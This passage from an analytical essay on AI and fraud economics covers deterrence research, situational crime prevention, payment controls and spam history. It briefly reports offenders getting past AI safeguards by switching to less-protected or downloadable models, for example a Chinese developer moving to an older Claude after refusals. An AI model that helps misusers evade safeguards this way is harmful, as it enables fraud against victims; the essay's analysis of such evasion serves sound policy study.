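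A ban also doesn't disable what the offender has already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on other models and kept working. A fake trading website would likewise keep working after its builder was banned.

Counts of use can also make AI look more protective than it is. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* quotes OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Models that warn potential victims do lower s, and an estimate of AI's total effect should include this. But the ratio does not show that AI reduces losses, because one offender can use a model to contact thousands of people, while a person who checks a suspicious text avoids at most one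 fraud.

### The cheapest adequate model

Suppose a romance scammer can use either of two companies' models, a downloadable model, or no AI. The profits below are invented, except for the $15 profit without AI, which comes from the earlier example.

| Option | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|
| Company A's model | $30 |
| Company B's model | $28 |
| Downloadable model | $25 |
| No AI | $15 |

Company A now introduces safeguards that cost the scammer $10 per attempt. Using A's model would now bring in only $20, so the scammer moves to B and earns $2 less than before. Company A sees the misuse disappear and may report a success, but the scammer has kept $13 of the $15 that AI added. If B introduces the same safeguards, the scammer moves to the downloadable model and keeps $10. Monitoring accounts can't remove that $10, because the scammer can use a downloadable model without an account.

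When a company adds safeguards to a model, a scammer using it generally loses either the cost those safeguards add or what they would lose by switching to the next best option, whichever is smaller. The cheapest model that can do the job well enough, including the cost its safeguards add, therefore limits how much any one company can achieve. For easy tasks, many models are good enough. The four cheapest models in Squire's experiment each cost less than half a cent per payment. Together they got a payment in 81% of their conversations and refused only once in 480. Grok refused every time, but this would cost a delivery-fee scammer almost nothing as long as one of these models was available.

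Direct evidence of switching comes mostly from outside fraud. ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI, later documents suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. Anthropic found that Zhipu, a Chinese developer trying to copy other models' hacking skills, gave up on one of Anthropic's best-protected models. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

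Fraudsters can also buy AI tools made for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group finds that the underground market in these tools matured in 2025 and made it easier for attackers with little skill or money to get started. The group knows of no direct way to stop criminals from developing their own tools.

To estimate how much its model increases fraud, a developer has to compare an offender's profit with the model available and without it, allowing in both cases for a switch to the next best option. Multiplying the model's uplift by the share of requests that get through leaves out this switching. Estimates of how many offenders would switch and how many would give up depend on the wider evidence about displacement.

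### When safeguards still reduce fraud

Safeguards hinder misuse most when the next best option is much worse. Anthropic describes a bird flu researcher, in a country it does not serve, who used two of its weaker models because safeguards on the stronger ones block that kind of research. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave only limited help. The fraud equivalent would be a task that only the best models can do, such as running a months-long romance scam without supervision. Safeguards on those models could delay that fraud until a downloadable model was good enough to do it.

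Companies can also act together. If A and B both protect their models, the scammer in the table loses $5 instead of $2. Anthropic shared what it knew about the dating apps with the developers of the other models involved, and OpenAI passed on signs of the Cambodian network to other companies. Sharing makes it more expensive for scammers to switch to another model, but only if that model's developer takes part.

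Newcomers are probably the easiest to discourage. A group that runs thousands of conversations can spread the effort of finding another model across all of them, while a beginner has to make that effort before earning any money. Someone only mildly interested in fraud might stop after a few refusals. Neither Mai and colleagues nor Squire tested this, because both used scripted requests rather than people who could lose patience.

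The information a company collects before a ban may be more useful than the ban itself. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details that identified the dating apps' publishers, which could help the app stores remove the apps. Losing the apps would cost the operator more than a new Claude account. Records of offenders' activity can also help investigators find them. *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (Claims Journal, June 2026) reported that Google was suing a suspected Chinese group over scam messages allegedly produced with AI. If such evidence leads to frozen accounts or arrests, it raises b or d, and offenders cannot reverse that increase by switching to another model.

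## How strongly the risk of being caught deters fraud

A rise in the detection probability, d, prevents more fraud the more strongly offenders respond to risk. Economists express the strength of this response as an elasticity. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 1% rise in d (from 10% to 10.1%, say) reduces offending by 0.5%. The largest estimates for other crimes are around −3, but police solve those crimes far more often than fraud.

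### Certainty and severity

Later research supports the early estimates that Becker cited, in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) finds that increasing police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) finds considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

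A later chapter by Nagin, also called *Deterrence*, narrows the claim to the risk of arrest. An offender goes to prison only after being arrested, prosecuted, convicted and sentenced. Almost all the evidence on certainty concerns arrest, so it doesn't show that convicting a larger share of the people arrested would deter anyone. Arrest may matter so much because people can lose their reputation and their family's respect whatever the court decides. An accountant who cheats local clients may have much more to lose in this way than a scammer whose friends are all in the same business.

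Nagin describes several studies of how the severity of punishment affects offending. In California, a third conviction for a serious felony could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious felony but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group that faced the long sentence. Lee and McCrary studied young people in Florida as they turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts, and detected no fall in offending. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, however, the threat of an imminent short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes that lengthening a short sentence deters people more than lengthening a long one.

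One of the largest elasticities for sentence length, −0.74, comes from a study of Italian prisoners who were released early with the rest of their sentences suspended. Each 10% increase in the time a prisoner would have to serve after reoffending went with 7.4% fewer new convictions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed this research, notes that prisoners with less time left to serve had also spent longer in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend. If so, the deterrent effect is smaller than −0.74 suggests, because part of that figure reflects the harm done by prison.

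The speed of punishment may matter as well. A review published by NSI (2024) ranks it second in importance, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure, because speed is hard to measure and some people would sensibly prefer to get a prison sentence over with.

### Police numbers

Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire a lot of police, so a simple comparison between cities can make the police look ineffective. Researchers therefore study changes in policing that are unrelated to local crime. In Washington, DC, for example, officials raised the terrorism alert level four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by about half during the alerts, and crime there fell.

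In a study of US cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary argue that inaccurate police counts may be a bigger problem than reverse causation. A recorded rise in police numbers that is really a clerical error has no effect on crime, so such errors make the police seem less effective than they are. After correcting for these errors, they estimate that the elasticity of crime with respect to police numbers is about −0.5, with each crime weighted by its cost. Their estimates for individual crimes include −0.67 for murder, −0.56 for robbery and −0.23 for burglary.

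These figures cannot replace an estimate of the response to d. A 1% larger police force probably raises the chance of arrest by less than 1%, which would make the response to arrest risk larger than the response to police numbers. But much of the effect of police numbers may have nothing to do with arrests. Nagin thinks that the police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops people from attempting a crime. Their presence can't deter a scammer working from another country, who never sees them.

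In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. This is a single case from long before the internet, and frauds take longer than robberies to come to light, but it suggests that an elasticity based on street policing would overstate the effect of policing on fraud.

### A direct estimate of the response to detection

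Another Danish event, a 2005 reform, provides a much better estimate. It allowed the police to take DNA from almost anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of people charged whose DNA went into the national database rose from 4% to almost 40% within months. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) compared people charged shortly before the change with people charged shortly after it. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a difference in their later offending could reasonably be attributed to the database.

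A DNA database also helps the police solve crimes, so the number of convictions might not change even if registered offenders commit fewer crimes. Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from detection by using the laboratory's processing time, which was usually up to four weeks. A charge within three weeks of a crime could not have resulted from a DNA match, so a fall in these fast charges had to come from deterrence.

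Over three years, registration reduced the average number of crimes per person by 0.52 from a baseline of 1.63, or 32%. It also raised the chance that the police would identify the offender by about 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 40%, a relative increase of 12%. The elasticity is therefore −32/12, or about −2.7. For property crime alone, it is −3.2.

Using −2.7 in an estimate for fraud would be a serious mistake. At that elasticity, doubling the risk of being caught would eliminate about 85% of offences. But the Danish offenders faced a risk of 40%, so a 12% increase added about 5 percentage points. Offenders would barely notice the same relative increase in a risk of 1 in 1,000.

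In the profit equation, the expected penalty is d times F, so the offender cares about the absolute change in d. The Danish results imply that each additional percentage point of risk cuts crime by about 6.8%. If that held at every level of risk, the elasticity would be proportional to the risk.

| Chance of being caught per crime | Implied elasticity | Effect of doubling the risk |
|---|---|---|
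| 10% | −0.68 | Large |
| 7% | −0.48 | 48% fewer crimes |
| 1% | −0.07 | 7% fewer crimes |
| 0.03% | −0.002 | 0.2% fewer crimes |

Assuming a constant effect per percentage point gives only a rough guide, because fraud brings different rewards and penalties from the crimes in the Danish data. Anker and colleagues also excluded crimes that the police almost never solve, such as bicycle theft, when they calculated the baseline risk. The risk of being caught for most online fraud is probably closer to that for bicycle theft than to that for burglary.

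### How rarely fraud leads to prison

Cornwell and Watkins report that courts in England and Wales sent 983 people to prison for fraud in the year to March 2024. Their cost figures imply about 3.2 million frauds against individuals that year, or roughly one prison sentence per 3,200 frauds. Victims reported only 14% of frauds to the police or the national reporting service, so there was about one prison sentence per 450 reported frauds. More people were charged than imprisoned, since some defendants are acquitted and others receive suspended or community sentences. But including frauds against businesses would make the estimated chance of prison even lower.

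The average sentence was 22.4 months, of which a prisoner typically serves half. The total time served comes to about two and a half hours per fraud when spread over all 3.2 million frauds. Even if an offender would pay £20 to avoid every hour in prison, day and night (about £175,000 a year), the expected penalty would be only about £50, or 5% of the average loss of £1,008.

By these figures, the risk assumed in the invented romance scam looks too high. At 1 in 5,000 per attempt, the expected penalty was $10, and doubling the risk would have cut the profit from $15 to $5. But if one fraud in 3,200 leads to prison and the scammer approaches 50 people for each one who agrees to pay, the risk is about 1 in 160,000 per attempt. The expected penalty is then 31 cents and the profit almost $25, so doubling the risk would cut the profit by only about 31 cents.

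Reducing the work each attempt takes weakens deterrence further. Even at the original risk of 1 in 5,000, a chatbot that cuts the work from three hours to one raises the profit from $15 to $45. Doubling the risk would then remove less than a quarter of the profit, instead of two-thirds.

The prison figures average over very different offenders. A person who defrauds an employer leaves a name and a paper trail, and is probably much more likely to be caught than a scammer abroad. A longer sentence would do little to deter the scammer. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, says that even draconian punishment is ineffective at deterring criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught.

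### What people believe about the risk

A rare punishment can still deter people who think it is common. The best evidence on this from a crime resembling fraud concerns tax evasion, which also involves deceiving someone for money and leaves plenty of time to think. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

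People who received a letter reported more income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. People who had been audited the year before also reported substantially more, which Kleven and colleagues interpret as the audit changing people's beliefs about the risk. Because chance determined who got an audit or a letter, differences in honesty between the groups can't explain these results.

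The experiment also found that people evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others reported directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the rate at 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. NBER's summary of the research, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall evasion rate more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance. This is encouraging for any system in which banks and phone companies share what they know about a payment. However, third-party reports make cheating hard as well as risky, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% doesn't measure deterrence alone.

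The effect of the letters also cannot be applied directly to scammers. The tax authority knows each taxpayer's name and address and can credibly promise to check their return, but the police cannot send a similar promise to a scammer they have not identified. The police can publicise arrests, which might lead some people to overestimate the risk of being caught.

Such beliefs may not last. Anker and colleagues expect offenders who overestimate the power of DNA databases to learn the true risk from experience or word of mouth. Scammers who share their experiences on a forum could learn quickly. Someone who has never committed fraud has no experience to correct a mistaken belief, so publicity is more likely to discourage newcomers than professionals.

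### Arrest, exposure and blocked payments

When a bank has only stopped a transfer, that belongs in b, not d, although people often say the fraudster has been "caught". Exposure is different from both, because it reveals who the offender is or that an identity is false. It may badly hurt a person with a local reputation, but a scammer who has lost only an invented name can make up another.

Blocked payments may affect profit much more than the risk of arrest does. In the romance example, the scammer would lose $1 per attempt if banks stopped 26% of payments instead of 25%, but only 31 cents if the risk of prison doubled from its level in England and Wales.

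Arrests also prevent the crimes that offenders would have committed while locked up. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and the profit equation leaves it out. An arrest that deters nobody can still reduce losses if the offender was prolific and nobody replaces them. This benefit would be small in a scam company that can hire a replacement within days, unless the police arrest the managers.

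### More attempts per offender

AI could make each fraud attempt less risky but still make the offender more likely to be arrested over a year, because it allows more attempts. Suppose a scammer makes 500 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to an arrest. If a chatbot allows 2,000 attempts a year and halves the risk of each one, the scammer's chance of being arrested that year rises from about 10% to about 18%.

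| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 2,000 |
| Risk per attempt | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of arrest within a year | 10% | 18% |
| Average attempts before arrest | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Average time before arrest | 10 years | 5 years |

The scammer's yearly risk nearly doubles, but the expected penalty per attempt falls from $10 to $5. A person who cares only about average profit therefore has more reason to commit fraud. A person who will not accept more than a 10% chance of prison in any year would make at most about 1,000 attempts with the chatbot. The police would stop the busier scammer sooner, but only after twice as many attempts.

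The risk per attempt might also rise with the number of victims, because each victim is a potential witness. If 2% of the people approached agree to pay, the scammer has 10 victims a year without AI and 40 with it. If 14% of victims report the fraud, there are one or two reports a year without AI and five or six with it. Several reports that mention the same bank account are more useful to an investigator than one, if someone connects them.

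### Does AI make fraudsters harder to catch?

AI reduces the number of people who know about a fraud. Most of the staff in the Myanmar scam operation that Gressel and colleagues studied did work that a chatbot could do. Many workers in such operations are trafficking victims who have good reason to talk to the police, and some have already described their work to researchers. An automated operation would have far fewer potential informants.

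AI translation also makes it easier to target people in countries where the offender has never lived. The victim's local police may then need help from a foreign government to make an arrest. And if the offender runs a downloadable model on a private computer, no AI company has a record of the conversations.

Offenders who use a company's model do leave such a record, as the company behind the dating apps did when it used Claude. Automated accounts also behave similarly, which may help investigators link frauds that would otherwise look unrelated. AI companies can take such evidence to court, as Google has, although suing people abroad falls far short of arresting them.

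This evidence suggests how AI could change d, but none of it measures the change. For a first estimate, it seems reasonable to assume that AI could change the risk of being caught per fraud by a factor of between one half and two. The lower end is more likely for an organised group abroad with its own models, and the upper end for an amateur who plans everything in an ordinary chatbot account.

### Values to use in an estimate

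For online fraud, a reasonable range for the elasticity of attempts with respect to the probability of detection is 0 to −0.5, with −0.1 as a working value. A value near zero is plausible if offenders know how rarely fraud leads to prison. The Danish results imply −0.1 if offenders think about 1.5% of frauds end in arrest, and −0.5 if they think about 7% do. Longer sentences do little to deter other criminals, so the response to them should be no stronger than the response to detection, and it is probably close to zero for scammers abroad.

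The next table applies these values to the possible effects of AI on detection.

| Elasticity | Attempts if AI halves the risk | Attempts if AI doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| −0.1 | 7% more | 7% fewer |
| −0.5 | 41% more | 29% fewer |

The range depends on a long extrapolation from burglars, thieves and violent offenders in Denmark to online fraudsters, and nobody knows what most online fraudsters believe about their chances of arrest. It also assumes that they respond to a one-percentage-point change in the risk of arrest about as strongly as the Danish offenders did. The effect could be much larger for fraud with a very thin margin, as it was for the romance scam when its profit fell from $15 to $5.

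The people whom AI draws into fraud may differ from those already committing it. Everyone in the Danish study had already faced at least one criminal charge, and first-time offenders responded more strongly to registration. In the first year, it cut the share convicted again by 71% among first-time offenders and by 30% among the rest. If people who have never offended are even more cautious, a higher risk of arrest would do more to keep new people out of fraud than to reduce attempts by established scammers.

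## How strongly small obstacles deter crime

The police catch few online fraudsters, but a bank or phone company can make fraud harder without catching anyone. Criminologists have studied such obstacles since the 1970s as part of situational crime prevention, which means reducing crime by changing the setting where it happens rather than the people who commit it. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, traces the approach to Home Office research on British institutions for young offenders, which suggested that whether a boy ran away depended more on how staff managed the institution than on his personality or background.

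Clarke insists that each measure should target a very specific crime. In one British city, burglars looking for cash or jewellery mostly walked to older houses near the centre, where better door and window security was a suitable measure. Burglars looking for televisions drove to newer suburbs, where a clearer view of parking places made more sense. Similarly, an obstacle to phishing may do nothing about romance scams.

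The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* sorts these measures into five groups by how they prevent crime. The table gives an example of each, with a possible equivalent for fraud.

| Route | Example | Equivalent for fraud | Effect on the offender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort | Steering locks | Identity checks for new bank accounts | Raises c |
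| More risk | Identity cards for taxi drivers | Phone numbers linked to real names | Raises d |
| Less reward | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | Freezing a payment before cash-out | Raises b |
| Fewer provocations | Efficient queues and polite service | Settling an employee's pay dispute quickly | Raises the profit a person would need |
| Fewer excuses | "Shoplifting is stealing" signs | Clear rules on expense claims | Raises the profit a person would need |

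Removing provocations and excuses may discourage an employee from padding an expense claim, but it is unlikely to affect the managers of a scam compound.

### Immobilisers, helmets and Caller ID

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its key. The European Union made the device compulsory in new cars from October 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thefts that moved to unprotected cars. Manufacturers had to fit the €50 device in 34 cars to prevent one theft, at a total cost of about €1,700.

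An earlier version, *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), describes the method in detail and covers 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. The rule requiring immobilizers applied according to a car's date of manufacture, regardless of its risk of theft, so van Ours and Vollaard could compare cars built before and after immobilizers became standard, adjusting for model, age and calendar year. Thieves stole cars with immobilizers about half as often as comparable cars without them.

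Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to older cars. Compared with similar cars before the change, thefts fell by about 37% for cars with the device and rose by about 30% for cars without it. (The paper gives 46% and 26%, but these are differences in logarithms, which only approximate percentages.) The effect on total theft therefore depends on how many cars have the device. If protected cars would otherwise have accounted for half of all thefts, total theft falls by only about 4%. The 40% figure probably describes a country where almost every car has an immobiliser. The estimate of displacement is imprecise.

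The device worked best against amateurs. Thefts of the cheapest types of car, which attract joyriders, fell by about half. Thefts of executive cars fell by about 15%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals could steal the key or tow the car, and after about ten years some learned to reprogram its electronics.

*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) examines an obstacle to theft that legislators created by accident. West Germany required helmets on faster motorcycles from 1976 but did not fine riders without them until August 1980. Once the fines began, a thief without a helmet was likely to attract police attention. The theft rate fell only after that, and by 1986 it had dropped by more than 60%. Other kinds of theft rose by 21% over the same period, so a general fall in crime cannot explain the drop. In London, motorcycle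 thefts fell by 24% in the year after a helmet law took effect in 1973.

A helmet is cheap, and a thief who plans to sell the motorcycle can bring one. Mayhew and colleagues infer that most of the thefts that stopped were unplanned and committed by young men who wanted excitement or a ride home. Few people commit a romance scam on impulse, so a similarly small obstacle would probably prevent a much smaller share of these scams. It might still deter someone idly wondering whether a chatbot could help them make money.

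The evidence on Caller ID is weaker. Clarke (1990), in *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers*, compared 57 telephone districts in New Jersey that had Caller ID and a call-tracing service with 155 that had neither. Over a year, the caseload of the phone company's complaints bureau fell by about 25% in the districts with these services and by about 4% in the others. But only about 15% of requests to the bureau for line monitoring concerned obscene calls. Customers may also have dealt with nuisance callers themselves instead of complaining, since they used the tracing service 23,728 times in October 1989 alone. Clarke accepts that only a survey of customers could show whether the calls had become less common.

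### Identity checks on Swedish cheques

*Macro-measures against Crime* (Knutsson and Kuhlhorn, 1981) describes the closest early case to modern payment fraud. In the 1960s, Swedish banks guaranteed cheques for less than 300 kronor. If a cheque was forged, the bank repaid the shop even if the staff had not asked for identification, so shops had no financial reason to ask. Reported cheque crimes rose from 10,019 in 1965 to 39,337 in 1970.

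In July 1971, the banks withdrew the guarantee and anyone paying by cheque had to show identification. Reported crimes fell to 7,315 in 1972, 81% below the 1970 number, and stayed below a quarter of their peak until 1978, when the study period ended.

Arrests had not prevented the earlier rise. The police consistently solved more than half of these crimes, and courts sentenced most of the active forgers. That rate overstates the risk of being caught for any one forgery, because one arrest could solve a series of crimes committed with the same chequebook. Even so, these forgers faced a far higher risk than online fraudsters do now, and a simple identity check seems to have done much more to reduce forgery than the arrests did.

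The check may have caused less than the full 81% fall. Cheques almost disappeared from shops in the first years after the change, and the statistics count total crimes rather than crimes per cheque, so part of the fall must have come from there being fewer cheques to forge. The guarantee also does not explain all of the earlier rise. *Bank Identity*, a history of identification by Swedish banks, describes how employers began paying wages into cheque accounts on a large scale in the early 1960s. Many more people then had chequebooks that thieves could steal.

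### Chip cards and bank transfers

Chip cards were meant to stop counterfeiting. The Atlanta Fed's *Counterfeit Cards Persist* (2025) explains that card readers receive magnetic stripe data unencrypted, so criminals can easily intercept and copy it. In many countries that introduced chips in the 2000s, counterfeiting became much harder, but online card fraud rose significantly right afterwards. The Kansas City Fed attributes the rise to fraudsters moving to purchases that don't require a physical card.

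The United States adopted chip cards in the mid-2010s, with mixed results. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported that counterfeit card fraud fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, while the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. Fox Business' *Why U.S. Counterfeit Credit Card Fraud Is Down 75%* cites Visa's finding that the value of counterfeit fraud at all US merchants fell by 46% between December 2015 and March 2018. The 75% in the headline is the largest fall Visa found.

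Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, found no fall in the rate of counterfeit fraud on one of the two main types of debit network. The Kansas City Fed reports that the rate fell on the other type. These results do not necessarily contradict Visa's, because Hayashi studied only debit cards and used data up to 2021.

US fraudsters could still copy the magnetic stripe that banks had left on the new chip cards. The Kansas City Fed suggests that this gave them little reason to move online. Between 2013 and 2015, before most merchants accepted chips, online fraud on one type of debit network rose from 2.1 to 8.5 cents per $100 spent. It rose by less than 3 cents over the next two years and then fell. On some networks, the chips may have neither prevented fraud nor displaced it, so the absence of a sudden jump in online fraud is not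 good evidence that they prevented fraud without displacing it.

Chips also don't stop fraud in which the victim is persuaded to pay. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024*, card fraud and fraud by manipulation of the victim rose more than other types in Sweden in 2023. In manipulation fraud, the caller often pretends to work for the victim's bank. Security checks offer limited protection if a caller can persuade the account holder to complete them.

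Several newer controls address this problem at different points. A payee-name check warns customers when the name they enter doesn't match the account's. It can expose someone posing as a well-known company, but a romance scammer can describe the mule as a friend. A registry of text senders makes it harder to send a message under a bank's name, which should lower s for phishing texts but not for scams that begin on a dating app. A payment delay gives the customer time to reconsider and the bank time to connect other complaints about the same account.

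Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives both banks a stronger reason to stop the payment, though it takes nothing from the scammer. The Swedish guarantee had the opposite effect, because it protected shops from losses they were best placed to prevent. But customers who expect a refund may be less careful, which would raise s.

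The effect of any one control on total fraud is hard to isolate, because banks introduced several within a few years while fraudsters were changing their methods. A fall in losses from bank transfers could also mean that scammers started asking for cryptocurrency or gift cards instead.

### Does crime just move elsewhere?

The usual objection to situational prevention is that closing one opportunity displaces crime to another place, time, target or method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations, which checked for displacement 572 times. They found displacement in 26% of the checks, and in 27% they found that crime also fell among targets the measure did not protect. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare crimes prevented with crimes displaced to nearby areas, the measures still reduced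 crime overall, on average.

The helmet and cheque studies support this conclusion. West Germany had about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts in 1986 than in 1980 but only about 6,000 more car thefts. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn followed people caught for cheque forgery in Stockholm in 1970, and none had a robbery conviction within two years, although Swedish commentators had feared that cheque forgers would turn to robbery. The forgers could have made up the lost income by stealing more on each occasion, which conviction records would not show.

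But displacement happens when offenders have a good substitute. After British manufacturers fitted steering locks to new cars in 1971, thefts of older cars rose. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that displacement is most likely when another crime serves the same purpose without much more effort or risk. Online card purchases were such a substitute for many counterfeiters, but robbery is a poor substitute for forging a cheque.

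Online fraudsters probably have more good alternatives than most offenders when a target or method is blocked. A burglar who moves to an unfamiliar district has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away, so displaced burglaries tend to stay nearby. A scammer can contact people in another country without travelling. Offenders who want money, especially professionals, are also more likely to look for another method than people who commit crimes out of anger or boredom. AI could make switching easier by translating a scam or explaining an unfamiliar payment system.

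The review offers limited reassurance on this point, because almost half of its checks looked for crime that had moved to another place and only 49 looked for a change of method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that researchers may miss offenders who switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. In addition, the 26% is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. It would therefore be unwise for an estimate of AI's effect on fraud to assume that only a quarter of the fraud stopped by an obstacle moves elsewhere.

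### Does removing an obstacle have the opposite effect?

These studies measure the effect of adding obstacles, but AI mostly removes them. If adding an obstacle cuts crime by 80%, and removing it has exactly the reverse effect, then removing it would increase crime fivefold. There are several reasons to expect a different result.

Adding one obstacle can be enough to stop a fraud, but removing one helps only people who can get past all the others. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to commit a fraud that requires good English and a mule account to collect the money. Of these, 100 have both, 300 have only the English, 100 have only an account and 500 have neither. A chatbot solves the language problem for the 600 who lack good English, but only the 100 of them who have an account can start committing the fraud.

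Crime also responds faster to a new obstacle than to the removal of an old one. Active offenders run into a new obstacle on their next attempt, while people who don't already commit fraud have to hear that an old one has gone and then learn everything else the fraud involves. Swedish cheque crime took five years to quadruple and less than two to fall by 81%, although the spread of chequebooks accounts for some of the slow rise. So a study that looks for extra fraud a few months after a new model's release could miss most of the eventual effect.

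The number of willing offenders limits the increase too. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn (1981), in *Controlling the Opportunity Structure*, found that people caught for cheque forgery in 1975 had more serious criminal histories than those caught in 1970. Their explanation is that easy opportunities attract people with milder records. Removing an obstacle could bring such people into fraud, but only if they are willing to deceive a victim directly, which they may find harder to justify than passing a bad cheque. But removing a language obstacle makes fraud possible for people in countries where few could have attempted it before. That group could be much larger than any that past studies have observed.

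Past investment can make an increase in fraud hard to reverse. Suppose a romance scam costs $5,000 to set up, and a newcomer expects to make 200 attempts before giving up. The newcomer needs a profit of at least $25 per attempt to recover the $5,000, so nobody would start at the $15 profit in the earlier example. A chatbot that raises the profit to $45 makes starting worthwhile. If a new safeguard later cuts the profit back to $15, it would deter further newcomers, but scammers who have already spent the $5,000 would still do better by continuing.

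Removing an obstacle may therefore have a smaller effect at first than adding it would, but the effect may last longer. None of these studies measures the size of the difference.

### From a study to a response per dollar

To predict how offenders will respond to a saving, an analyst needs to know how strongly attempts respond to each dollar of cost. If an obstacle adds Δc to the cost of an attempt and the number of attempts falls from Q₀ to Q₁, the response per dollar is

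$$k = \frac{\ln(Q_0/Q_1)}{\Delta c}$$

Suppose a payee-name check raises the share of romance-scam payments that banks stop from 25% to 35%. In the earlier example, this would reduce the scammer's expected revenue by $10 per attempt, which affects profit as much as a $10 rise in cost. If attempts fell by 20%, k would be ln(1/0.8)/10, or about 0.022, so each extra dollar of cost would reduce attempts by about 2.2%.

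If a chatbot saves an offender two hours, valued at $15 an hour, each attempt costs $30 less. If offenders respond as strongly to savings as to added costs, attempts increase by about 95% (a factor of $e^{0.022 \times 30}$). If they respond only half as strongly to savings, attempts increase by about 40%.

The classic studies do not report Δc. An immobiliser costs the manufacturer €50, but that figure does not measure what a thief would spend to steal the key or hire a truck. The device may make theft impossible for someone who only knows how to hot-wire a car, and that obstacle cannot be expressed as a sum of money. The Swedish study does not give the price of a false identity document. Caller ID adds risk rather than cost, and Clarke could measure only complaints.

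An analyst could guess the missing number, but the result would depend heavily on the guess. West German motorcycle thefts fell by about 60%. If having to carry a helmet deterred thieves as much as a €5 charge, k is about 0.18 per euro. If it deterred them as much as a €50 charge, k is about 0.018. A €10 saving would multiply thefts by about six with the first value, but raise them by only 20% with the second.

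Payment controls are more promising, because banks can record how many payments they stop and how long they delay the rest. Researchers would still need to count attempts that fail before the victim tries to pay, perhaps from reports to dating apps and phone companies. They would also need data from more than one bank, because scammers may respond to a strict check at one bank by moving to another bank's customers. Attempts against the first bank could then fall by 20% while total fraud stays the same. A check that all banks introduce at the same time would give a better estimate of k, if researchers also count payments by card, cash and cryptocurrency.

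## What happened when earlier technologies made fraud cheaper

Bulk email, internet telephony, phishing kits, instant payments and online lending each made some part of fraud cheaper or easier. Their history gives a rough idea of how much fraud attempts and losses grow when that happens.

### Bulk email

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compares spam with advertising by post. A thousand letters cost between $250 and $1,000 to produce and deliver, and about 2.15% of recipients responded. A spammer could pay someone a little under $80 to send a million emails, or about 8 cents per thousand. A letter cost at least 3,000 times as much as an email.

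To find out what spammers got for this money, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled remotely). Storm's operators passed their instructions through some of the infected machines, and the researchers ran eight of these relays. They changed the links in outgoing spam so that recipients who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Over 26 days, 347.6 million emails led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88.

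| | Letters | Pharmacy spam |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per thousand messages | $250 | $0.08 |
| Response rate | 1 in 47 | 1 in 33,000 visited the site |
| Cost per response | $12 | $2.64 |
| Purchase rate | Not given | 1 in 12.4 million |
| Cost per purchase | Not given | $993 |

Sending a message had become over 3,000 times cheaper, but getting someone to visit the website cost only about four times less than getting a response to a letter. Getting someone to make a purchase cost about ten times what the customer would have paid.

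At that price, hiring someone to send the spam would have lost money. Pharmacies typically paid spammers about half of each sale, so Kanich and colleagues calculate that sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile. They infer that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid only to develop and maintain the botnet. They estimate the campaign's total sales at about $7,000 a day, far below a widely quoted claim that Storm made millions of dollars a day. They also warn strongly against using their purchase rate in other contexts, since it comes from a single campaign and only 28 purchases.

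### Where the savings went

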